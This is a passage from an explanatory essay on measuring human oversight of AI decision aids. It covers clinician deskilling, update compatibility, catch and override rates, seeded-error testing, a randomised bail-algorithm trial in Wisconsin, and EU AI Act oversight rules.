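Detection without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5), and adjusting for the patients' age and sex barely changed the estimate. Budzyń and colleagues point out that if doctors who are used to AI do worse without it, earlier trials that compared their work with and without AI will have exaggerated its benefit. In the later period, AI seems to raise detection by about three percentage points, but the doctors had found more adenomas before they had it.

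A change in patients may explain some or all of the fall. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the centres used the freed capacity to see more people from their waiting lists. The number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. The table shows detection falling with the AI on as well as off, as it would if the new patients had fewer adenomas. Lost skill could produce the same pattern if the AI made up for only part of it. The two centres with the highest initial rates also had the largest falls, as one would expect if those rates were high partly by chance. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so they could not check whether doctors hurried because they were busier.

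Three months is also a short time to lose a skill acquired over an average of 27 years. The doctors may have kept the skill but looked less carefully on days without the AI's prompts. A hospital could probably correct inattention sooner than it could retrain doctors who had lost the skill. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy did not change, so the doctors may mainly have missed less dangerous growths.

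The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found no direct evidence of skill loss from medical AI beyond this study. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) has since followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

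| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjustment, neither group's results differed significantly between the first period and the last, so the trial found no lasting learning or loss. The apparent gain from 31.9% to 36.3% arose largely because the doctors with high detection rates did most of the later procedures.

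The Norwegian result does not rule out a loss, because the 95% interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The Norwegian doctors also stopped using the AI completely, while the Polish doctors kept switching between days with and without it. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls another colonoscopy study, by Okumura and colleagues, a reassuring signal.

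These studies provide little evidence about people who learn a task with an AI from the start. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such users may never acquire the skills they need to oversee the AI. A before-and-after comparison could not detect this because these users have no earlier unaided performance to compare against.

### Learning from outcomes

People can also get better at working with an AI, especially if they find out which answers were right. Berger and colleagues' reanalysis gave weak evidence that such feedback helps. However, *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) found that physicians can see every outcome and still fail to learn that an AI is wrong.

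In one experiment, 105 physicians decided whether to give a new drug to each of 60 invented patients. An AI had labelled half the patients highly sensitive to the drug and half less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, because 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated ones recovered whatever their label. The physicians learned each patient's outcome immediately, but they generally continued to trust the labels. In a second experiment, the drug had no effect, and the physicians failed to realise that either.

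Acting on an AI's label can produce evidence that seems to confirm it. Suppose a physician treats all 30 patients labeled "highly sensitive" to a treatment, and 21 recover. She treats only 20 of the 30 labeled "less sensitive", and 14 of them recover, along with 2 of the 10 she left untreated. The totals of 21 and 16 recoveries seem to support the AI. To find the mistake, she has to compare only the treated patients, who recovered at the same rate (70%) in both groups. Real doctors have more information than a label and an outcome, but their feedback is slower and less complete.

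### Updates that break what users have learned

In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested what happens when an update changes the pattern of an AI's errors. Online workers sorted 150 boxes as defective or sound with help from an AI that was right 80% of the time and failed on boxes with a certain combination of features, such as blue squares. Accepting a right answer earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and working out the answer without the AI earned nothing. Always accepting would earn $0.8 \times 4 - 0.2 \times 16 = 0$ cents on average, so workers could make money only by learning when to distrust the AI.

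Halfway through the experiment, an update raised the AI's accuracy to 85%. For some workers, the update only removed errors (the AI might now fail on small blue squares instead of all blue squares), and their scores rose. For others, the AI began to fail on boxes it had previously got right. These workers had to learn the new pattern of errors from their own losses, and their scores fell below those of workers whose AI had not changed.

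Bansal and colleagues illustrate the danger with a doctor who uses an AI to predict which patients will return to hospital. To add illustrative numbers, suppose there are 1,000 patients, half of them elderly, and the old AI makes 50 errors, all on younger patients. The doctor has learned this, so she accepts its predictions for elderly patients and checks the others, catching 80% of the errors and adding none of her own. The new AI makes only 20 errors.

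| | Old AI | New AI, errors on elderly patients | New AI, errors on younger patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI accuracy | 95% | 98% | 98% |
| AI errors | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| Errors the doctor catches | 40 | 0 | 16 |
| Wrong final decisions | 10 | 20 | 4 |

If the new errors are all on elderly patients, the AI's errors fall by more than half but wrong decisions double, because the doctor is still carefully checking other patients instead.

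To measure how far an update preserves what worked before, Bansal and colleagues define a *compatibility score*:

$$C = \frac{\text{cases that both versions get right}}{\text{cases that the old version got right}}$$

The score in the middle column is 930/950, or about 98%, but a high score does not guarantee that an update is safe. It measures how many new errors the update introduces, not whether they occur in cases the user has stopped checking. Bansal and colleagues also give a definition that covers only the cases where a user trusts the AI. It would reveal this problem, but the developer would have to know when each user trusts the AI.

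Ordinary retraining does not ensure compatibility. Bansal and colleagues trained models to predict reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. Every model became better at ranking cases by risk, but the compatibility scores ranged from only 40% to 76%. As a remedy, they add a penalty to the training objective for errors on cases that the old version got right:

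$$L_c = L + \lambda_c D$$

Here $L$ is the usual penalty for errors, $D$ is the extra penalty and $\lambda_c$ sets its weight. A larger weight makes updates more compatible but eventually less accurate. In tests, developers could often make updates somewhat more compatible while losing little accuracy.

An update can also suit most users and harm a few, because people learn different things about the same AI. Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020), in *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, adapted the training objective to individual users. This improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy by around 20% on average and by up to 300% for some users. But a hospital that gave each of 20 radiologists a personal version would have 20 joint systems to test.

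### What monitoring can detect

The easiest figure to collect is the *override rate*, the share of cases in which the final decision differs from the AI's answer. It is hard to interpret alone. Suppose a radiologist's override rate falls from 7.8% to about 3%. The software may have improved, or she may have stopped checking:

| Per 1,000 scans | At first | Better AI | Less checking |
|---|---|---|---|
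| AI error rate | 10% | 2% | 10% |
| Catch rate | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| False override rate | 2% | 2% | 1% |
| Overrides | 78 | 32 | 29 |
| Wrong final reports | 58 | 28 | 89 |

Time spent and clicks made are not conclusive evidence of effective oversight. *Looks Fine to Me* found no single behaviour that consistently indicated it, and some participants stayed active in a conversation with an AI without thinking about its content.

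Disagreement between the AI and people's independent first answers is more informative. Suppose each physician in the heart-sound trial was right 80% of the time alone and made errors independently of the AI. They would disagree with it on 26% of sounds in block 1 and 44% in block 2. For one physician, that is a rise from about three sounds in ten to about four, which could easily be chance. For the 24 who judged first, it is a rise from about 62 disagreements in 240 answers to about 106. A hospital that pooled their answers could detect a problem that each physician might miss. It would still have to find out whether the AI or the physicians had got worse, and it would not detect mistakes that both began to make. Schlicker and colleagues also want hospitals and developers to share the monitoring, because both can track changes across many patients.

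Later diagnoses can show who was right, but they take time and are few. In the AI group of the Swedish screening trial, about 15 women in 10,000 had a cancer diagnosed between screenings. At that rate, a clinic that screens 10,000 women a year would often see between 8 and 23 such cancers by chance, so even a 50% increase could go unnoticed. For each missed cancer, the clinic should record what the AI displayed at the time, including "no findings", so that there is a record of the cancers the AI failed to flag.

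Periodic unaided work shows whether people's own skills are holding up, and may help to preserve them. Reliably detecting a fall as large as the Polish one would take about 800 colonoscopies in each period. A doctor who did five a week without AI would need more than three years to do that many, so a hospital has to pool its doctors' results or use a more sensitive test. Unaided work may also be worse for patients. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points. Radiologists can avoid this risk by practising on archived scans with known diagnoses.

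When new software arrives, the clinic can also run both versions on its archive of old scans, list the errors that only the new one makes, and warn its radiologists about any that occur in cases where they have learned to trust the AI. It still has to remeasure the catch rate and the false override rate with its own staff, for example by seeding errors.

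## Testing the joint system

A clinic may know how accurate its radiologists are and how accurate its AI is, and still not know how often their joint reports are right. To find out, it has to test them together. Here is a procedure for a mammography clinic, which other organisations could adapt:

1. Write down the task, who the readers are, the exact version of the AI, what appears on the screen and when, and who settles disagreements. The result will hold only for this combination.
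2. Collect scans whose true diagnoses the clinic knows, including enough of the kinds that people or the AI find hard.
3. Measure the accuracy of the radiologists alone, the AI alone and the two together.
4. On some of the scans, have the radiologists record a first judgment before they see the AI's label.
5. Report the catch rate and the false override rate separately, with a margin of error for each.
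6. Break both rates down by patient group and by the severity of the error.
7. Decide what result would be good enough before looking at the data.

Measuring the AI alone takes little more than running it, but measuring the radiologists with and without it takes some planning because they may remember scans they have already seen. One solution is for each radiologist to read half the scans with the AI and half without, wait a month or more, and then swap the halves.

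The radiologists should also work at their usual pace, with their usual interruptions. Karraz and Shahin cite a study by Jacobs and colleagues in which an AI's recommendations influenced clinicians' treatment decisions even when the recommendations were poor, and more so when the clinicians were under greater mental load. A test in a quiet room could therefore overestimate the catch rate.

Asking the radiologists whether the AI helped is not enough. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes a study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in which software developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had finished 20% faster.

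*From Accuracy to Readiness* (Lee, 2026) proposes calculating results from a log of what people did. One measure, *avoidable error*, is the difference in accuracy between the final decisions and those of someone who always picked the right answer when either the person's first judgment or the AI's output was right. In the knee study, such a person would have been right 94.6% of the time and the radiologists were right 77.3%, so the avoidable error was about 17 percentage points. Lee also counts *near-misses*, where a high-risk disagreement almost led to a wrong decision. For example, a radiologist might wrongly change her report to "clear" because of the AI's label, then change it back before signing. Her signed report would be right, so a test that scored only signed reports would not detect the near-miss.

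### How a first judgment changes the test

A clinic can calculate the catch rate and the false override rate from the AI's output, the final decision and the truth. To find out why those rates are high or low, it also needs each radiologist's first judgment, made before she sees the AI's output. If she signs a wrong "clear" label, her first judgment shows whether she had overlooked the tumour or had seen it and then deferred to the AI. More practice at reading scans might help if she overlooked it, but if she deferred, she would need better cues about when to trust the AI. First judgments also let the clinic measure separately the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely and the loss from following it on the wrong cases.

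However, asking for a first judgment changes the behaviour that the clinic is trying to measure. A radiologist who has to enter an answer before she sees the label must examine the scan first, which she might not otherwise do, and she may then be reluctant to change her answer. If the clinic normally shows the label at once, it would be testing a different joint system from the one its patients depend on. The size of the effect is hard to predict. Deciding first reduced over-reliance in the experiment on ingredient swaps but made no significant difference in the heart-sound trial.

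The clinic can measure the effect of first judgments by having radiologists record their own judgment before seeing the AI's label on a random quarter of the scans, and showing the label immediately on the rest. It calculates its two main rates from the rest, which are read in the usual way. The random quarter shows who corrected whom, and comparing the final decisions in the two sets shows how much the extra step changed them. The radiologists should read the two sets in separate sessions, because a habit of judging first could carry over from one scan to the next.

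### Reporting the two rates

Here are invented results for 1,000 scans, 200 of which show cancer. The AI is wrong on 100 of them.

| AI's output | Scans | Wrong final reports | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a cancer | 20 | 15 | Catch rate 25% |
| Flagged a healthy woman | 80 | 35 | Catch rate 56% |
| Rightly flagged a cancer | 180 | 9 | False override rate 5% |
| Rightly cleared a healthy woman | 720 | 9 | False override rate about 1% |

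Overall, the radiologists catch 50% of the AI's errors and override 2% of its correct answers, which reduces total errors from 100 to 68. But the final reports miss 24 cancers, while the AI alone would have missed only 20. The improvement comes entirely from false alarms, which fall from 80 to 44.

The test set contains far more cancer than a screening clinic would see, so the clinic has to reweight the results. If 100 of 10,000 screened women have cancer, the AI alone would miss 10 cancers and recall 990 healthy women. The AI and radiologists together would miss 12 cancers and recall about 545 healthy women. The clinic has to decide whether avoiding 445 unnecessary recalls is worth two more missed cancers. The reweighting assumes that the rates of missed cancers and unnecessary recalls stay the same when cancer is rare.

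### Joint Activity Testing

In the table above, every AI output is either right or wrong. But when an AI gives a probability, that probability can be slightly or very wrong, and people may respond differently to small and large errors. Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University developed *Joint Activity Testing* to measure how people perform across this range.

Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes their test of 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed ten intensive-care cases, with vital signs and laboratory results, and rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10. The researchers compared four displays:

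- no AI
- the AI's prediction, as a percentage, of how likely the patient was to need emergency care
- notes from the AI that highlighted relevant data
- both the prediction and the notes

Good performance meant high concern for patients who had an emergency and low concern for those who did not. The researchers then related performance to how far the AI's prediction was from the truth. For a patient who had an emergency, a prediction of 10% would be much further from the truth than one of 90%.

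Participants who saw the most accurate predictions did 53% to 67% better than without AI, and those who saw the most misleading ones did 96% to 120% worse. The university reports the same results as gains of 50% to 60% and losses of over 100%. According to the caption in AI Frontiers, the percentages measure the change in concern relative to how well participants could distinguish emergency from non-emergency patients without AI. They are not changes in accuracy, which could not fall by more than 100%.

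For example, suppose the average concern without AI is 7 for emergency patients and 4 for the others, a gap of three points. With a 60% gain, concern moves 1.8 points in the right direction. With a 120% loss, it moves 3.6 points in the wrong direction, so an emergency patient's rating falls from 7 to 3.4. Participants would then be less worried about her than they normally are about a non-emergency patient.

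An average could hide this. If the AI improves performance by 60% on nine patients out of ten and reduces it by 110% on the tenth, the average gain is 43%. The average would stay positive until the AI misled participants about more than a third of the patients. A hospital that saw only the average might install the system without knowing that its nurses would miss some emergencies they could have recognised alone.

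Testing the nurses and the AI separately would not have revealed the problem either. The AI did poorly on some cases that participants found easy without it, so the two seemed to have complementary strengths. But participants misjudged those easy cases when they saw misleading predictions for them. Adding notes to the predictions made no significant difference, even when the highlighted data did not support the prediction. Rayo said that the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, overwhelmed any effect of the notes.

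Participants rated their concern rather than making clinical decisions, and they could not go and look at the patient as a nurse on a ward could. Most were undergraduates, and the 12 licensed nurses were too few to show how well experienced staff would cope. The test also deliberately covered a wide range of AI performance, so its overall average would not apply to a ward where the AI is rarely very wrong. A hospital should measure how often its own AI's predictions are wrong by each amount, and weight the test's results for each amount accordingly.

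### How many cases a test needs

The catch rate depends only on cases where the AI is wrong, so even a large test may provide little evidence about it. To estimate a catch rate $c$ to within a margin $d$ at the usual 95% confidence level, a clinic needs about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,c(1-c)}{d^2}$$

If clinicians catch about 50% of the AI's errors and the clinic wants to know that rate to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence, the test must include about $3.84 \times 0.25 / 0.01 = 96$ AI errors. An AI that is wrong on 2% of scans makes about that many in 4,800 scans.

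| AI error rate | Scans needed for a margin of 10 points | For a margin of 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 960 | 3,840 |
| 2% | 4,800 | 19,200 |
| 0.1% | 96,000 | 384,000 |

The false override rate is much easier to measure because most of the AI's labels are correct. The same 4,800 scans would include about 4,700 correct labels, enough to estimate a false override rate of 2% to within 0.4 points.

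Estimating a separate catch rate for women with dense tissue would require 96 errors on their scans alone. If the true catch rate is 50% with one version of the software and 60% with another, the clinic would need nearly 400 errors from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For errors so serious that radiologists should never miss one, the bound for failure-free testing applies, where $n$ is the number of such errors they have caught without missing any.

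These figures assume that every error comes from a separate case. If ten radiologists each read the same ten mislabelled scans, the clinic has 100 judgments but only ten scans, and one very faint tumour could account for ten of the failures. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of judgments by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of readers per scan and $\rho$ measures how similar their results are on the same scan. If $\rho$ is 0.3, the divisor is 3.7, and the 100 judgments are equivalent to about 27 independent ones. The same problem limits Joint Activity Testing. Testing 462 participants gives a good estimate of how people respond to particular patients, but because each participant saw only ten cases, it is less clear how they would respond to other patients.

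### Seeded errors

The clinic can learn how the radiologists respond to the AI's errors without having them read all 4,800 scans. At one second per scan, the AI can label them all in 80 minutes, and if the clinic knows the true diagnoses, it can pick out the 96 scans that the AI got wrong. It can then mix these with 864 that the AI got right and have the radiologists read the resulting 960.

The clinic could also slip the 96 scans into the radiologists' daily work. A known mistake placed among real cases is called a *seeded error*. Airport security uses the same method. Software adds an image of a gun or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, records whether the screener reports it, and then reveals that it was fake.

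The main objection to seeding is that it makes errors more common and so makes people more alert. In the set of 960 scans, the AI is wrong 10% of the time instead of 2%, so the measured catch rate may be higher than the rate in ordinary work.

Spreading the seeded errors out reduces this effect. Suppose 20 radiologists each read 480 scans and one scan in 100 is a seeded error. Together they still see 96 seeded errors, but the share of wrong labels each radiologist sees rises only from 2% to about 3%.

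The clinic can also seed errors at more than one rate to check whether seeding itself changes the result. If radiologists catch 45% of seeded errors when 1% of scans are seeded and 57% when 5% are, then seeding is making them more alert. Extending the trend in a straight line suggests a catch rate of about 42% with no seeding, although the real relationship may not be linear. Immediate feedback would probably add to the effect, so a clinic that only wants to measure the catch rate can wait until the end of the month to tell radiologists which scans it seeded. It must keep the seeded reports out of patients' records in the meantime.

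Seeded errors should also resemble the AI's real mistakes. If a tester labels a scan with a large tumour "clear", almost any radiologist will notice, and the test will overstate the catch rate. Testers can avoid this by using the AI's own past errors, until an update changes the kinds of errors it makes. The seeds should include cancers that the AI failed to flag, since these are the errors Karraz and Shahin expect clinicians to check least.

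A hospital might keep seeding errors permanently to keep radiologists more alert. Seeding would then be part of the joint system, and the measured catch rate would apply for as long as the seeding continued. But the seeded errors would also make the AI seem less accurate than it is, so radiologists might override more of its right answers. The hospital would have to check whether the increase in false overrides cancelled the benefit.

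### When the right answer is unknown

Testers often don't know the correct answer for every case. For example, a clinic usually does biopsies only on women whose scans look suspicious. If it tests the joint system only on those women, it will leave out most of the cancers that both the radiologist and the AI missed. Researchers call this the *selective labels problem* because the decision they want to evaluate also determines which outcomes they can see. Following the other women until their next screening helps, but it takes a year or more and doesn't detect every cancer.

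Testers may also use a *proxy*, something easier to observe than what they want to know. For example, courts want to know whether a person will commit a crime, but records show only whether the police arrested that person again. Some people commit crimes without being caught, and the police sometimes arrest innocent people.

Even a fairly accurate proxy can badly distort the catch rate. Suppose an AI makes yes-or-no decisions and is wrong in 20 of 1,000 cases. The reviewer catches half of its errors and wrongly overrides 2% of its right answers. The recorded "truth" is wrong in 5% of cases, independently of the AI:

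| | Cases | Reviewer's decision matches the record |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong, record right | 19 | 9.5 |
| AI right, record wrong | 49 | 1 |
| Apparent AI errors | 68 | 10.5 |

In 49 of the AI's 68 apparent errors, the AI was right and the record was wrong. As a result, the reviewer seems to catch only 15% of the AI's errors when she actually catches 50%. This problem is worst when the AI is very accurate, because errors in the record can then outnumber the AI's own. A tester should therefore recheck the records for the apparent AI errors before concluding that reviewers are careless.

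In other cases the experts disagree. A panel of three radiologists might split two to one over whether an old scan showed a visible tumour. Discarding such scans would make the test easier than real work, and treating the majority's view as certain would hide the doubt. The clinic can instead calculate how much the disputed scans could change the result. Suppose the panel agrees that the AI was wrong on 84 scans, and the reviewer caught 45 of those errors. The panel disagrees about whether the AI was wrong on another 12, of which the reviewer followed the AI on nine and overruled it on three. If the AI was wrong on only those three, her catch rate is 48 out of 87, or 55%. If it was wrong on only those nine, her catch rate is 45 out of 93, or 48%. The panel's disagreement makes little difference to the result. The panel members should not see the AI's label, or they may agree with it for the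 same reasons the reviewer did.

### A randomised test in a Wisconsin court

Selective labels are a particular problem in criminal courts. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release the person without a payment, on a "signature bond", or to require cash bail. If the judge sets bail, nobody can observe what the person would have done after release on a signature bond.

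Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, found a way to compare the judge and an algorithm despite this. They studied the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which uses a person's age and criminal history to score the risk that they will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A fixed formula turns these scores into a recommendation for a signature bond or cash bail. The trial randomised whether the judge saw the PSA in each case, and the analysis covers 1,891 cases.

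| | Judge without the PSA | Judge with the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Both favoured a signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Both favoured cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| PSA favoured bail, judge chose a signature bond | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| PSA favoured a signature bond, judge chose bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |

Seeing the PSA brought the judge's decisions slightly closer to its recommendations, but the judge set bail in about 25% of cases with or without it.

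To find out whether the decisions became more accurate, the researchers needed to compare two kinds of error: signature bonds for people who went on to offend, and bail for people who would not have offended. They could observe only the former. But because they had assigned cases at random, each group should contain about the same share of people who would not offend if released on a signature bond. If the judge gives signature bonds to fewer of these people in one group, more of them must have received unnecessary bail. In symbols,

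$$B_1 - B_0 = S_0 - S_1$$

where $B$ is the share of cases with unnecessary bail and $S$ is the share of people who received a signature bond and did not offend. The subscript is 1 for cases where the judge saw the PSA and 0 for the others.

For example, suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people. Without the PSA, the judge gives signature bonds to 750 people, of whom 150 offend and 600 do not. With the PSA, the judge gives them to 740, of whom 145 offend and 595 do not. The PSA group has five fewer signature bonds for people who offend, but it must have about five more cases of unnecessary bail because five fewer people who do not offend get signature bonds. The total number of errors is therefore about the same, and we can work this out without knowing how many people received unnecessary bail in either group.

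The method assumes that the PSA affects people's behaviour only through the judge's decision. This assumption would fail if, for example, the judge told people their scores and they behaved differently as a result. The method also assumes that one case does not affect the next. A judge who has seen many scores might start to assess risk as the PSA does, even in cases without a score, which would make the two groups more alike. The researchers used only first arrests to make this second assumption more plausible, but that would not stop a judge from learning from earlier scores.

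The PSA never made decisions alone, so its accuracy is harder to estimate. When the judge chose a signature bond and the PSA favoured bail, the outcome shows which was right, but in the opposite case no one knows whether the person would have offended on a signature bond. The researchers could still calculate a range for the PSA's accuracy by assuming first that all these people would have offended, and then that none would. They narrowed the range by combining information from both groups.

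Seeing the PSA did not significantly change the judge's error rate. Following the PSA alone would have led to substantially more unnecessary bail than the judge imposed. For new crimes of any kind, however, its total error rate was not clearly higher than the judge's, because it might also have led to fewer signature bonds followed by a new crime. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the judge was clearly better only if unnecessary bail was at least 1.78 times as bad as a signature bond followed by a new crime. Below that threshold, the data favoured neither. For new violent crimes the threshold was only 0.35, so the judge was better even if the two errors were equally bad.

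They also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, a language model, and asked it to choose between a signature bond and bail. It too was harsher than the judge. Llama 3 is now an old model and received only a short list of facts about each person, so this result is weak evidence of what a current system could do with the full case file.

The results are interim and cover only about 40% of the cases in the trial, all from one county, but they fit the wider evidence. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026) reviews research on AI in criminal justice and finds that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

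Hospitals could use the same design even when only some patients have a definitive test. They could show the AI's output for a random selection of patients and compare those decisions with the ones made without it.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act classes some uses of AI as high-risk, including certain uses in hiring, credit scoring and criminal justice. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people responsible for oversight must be able to:

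- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for signs that it is malfunctioning
- remain aware of the risk of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop the system safely

When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other biometric data, the EU AI Act requires two people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions. Article 26 requires organisations using high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

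The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amending law moved them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

Laws rarely mention automation bias by name, and being aware of the bias may do little to prevent it. Wrong advice still influenced the physicians in the first trial by Qazi's group, despite their training.

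Article 14 does not set a minimum catch rate or require anyone to measure the catch rate. Other parts of the Act require providers to test their AI systems against measures chosen in advance and to state the systems' accuracy, but not to measure the error rate of the decisions people make with them. AI Frontiers makes a similar criticism of both Article 14 and the main American guidance on AI risk. A regulator could argue that oversight is not "effective" unless somebody has measured its effect, but the Article does not specify what evidence would be enough.

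Some older rules set a precedent for requiring organisations to measure how well reviewers perform. US regulations require mammography clinics to compare each radiologist's positive findings with biopsy results at least once a year. EU aviation rules require baggage screeners to take regular image-recognition tests. Neither rule requires separate results for cases where an AI was right and cases where it was wrong.

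### Do oversight rules assume too much?

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that such policies have two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people cannot do what the policies expect of them, such as noticing when an algorithm is wrong. Second, the policies give a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a flawed algorithm because a person will check it, and then avoid responsibility for any harm because that person was supposed to prevent it.

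The Wisconsin study partly answers Green's criticisms. The judge often rejected the PSA's recommendations and imposed less unnecessary bail than the PSA would have done alone, so leaving the final decision to a person did protect people from a harsher algorithm. But the judge did just as well without the PSA. The result therefore supports keeping the judge more than introducing the algorithm, and it doesn't answer Green's second criticism.

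Another reply is that people's ability to oversee an AI depends on their circumstances. An institution could use Sterz and colleagues' four conditions for effective oversight to decide what to change, such as giving reviewers more time, better information or the power to intervene. Catch rates in the experiments also varied widely, from about 20% among the inexperienced mammogram readers to 66% in the knee study. This is a good reason not to assume that oversight always fails, but it doesn't help an agency that has never measured how well its own reviewers do.

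Green wants agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that using it is appropriate and that evidence supports the kind of oversight they plan. The public should then be able to review their case. He does not propose simply removing people from these decisions. Someone more optimistic about human oversight could accept his requirement too, because testing would show where oversight works.

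Small organisations would find such a rule hard to follow. A clinic that reads 2,000 scans a year with an AI that is wrong on 2% of them would have only 40 errors to test its reviewers on, so it would need to seed errors or pool results with other clinics. The rule would also have to cover how often reviewers overrule the AI when it is right, because on yes-or-no decisions a reviewer could catch every error by overruling the AI every time.
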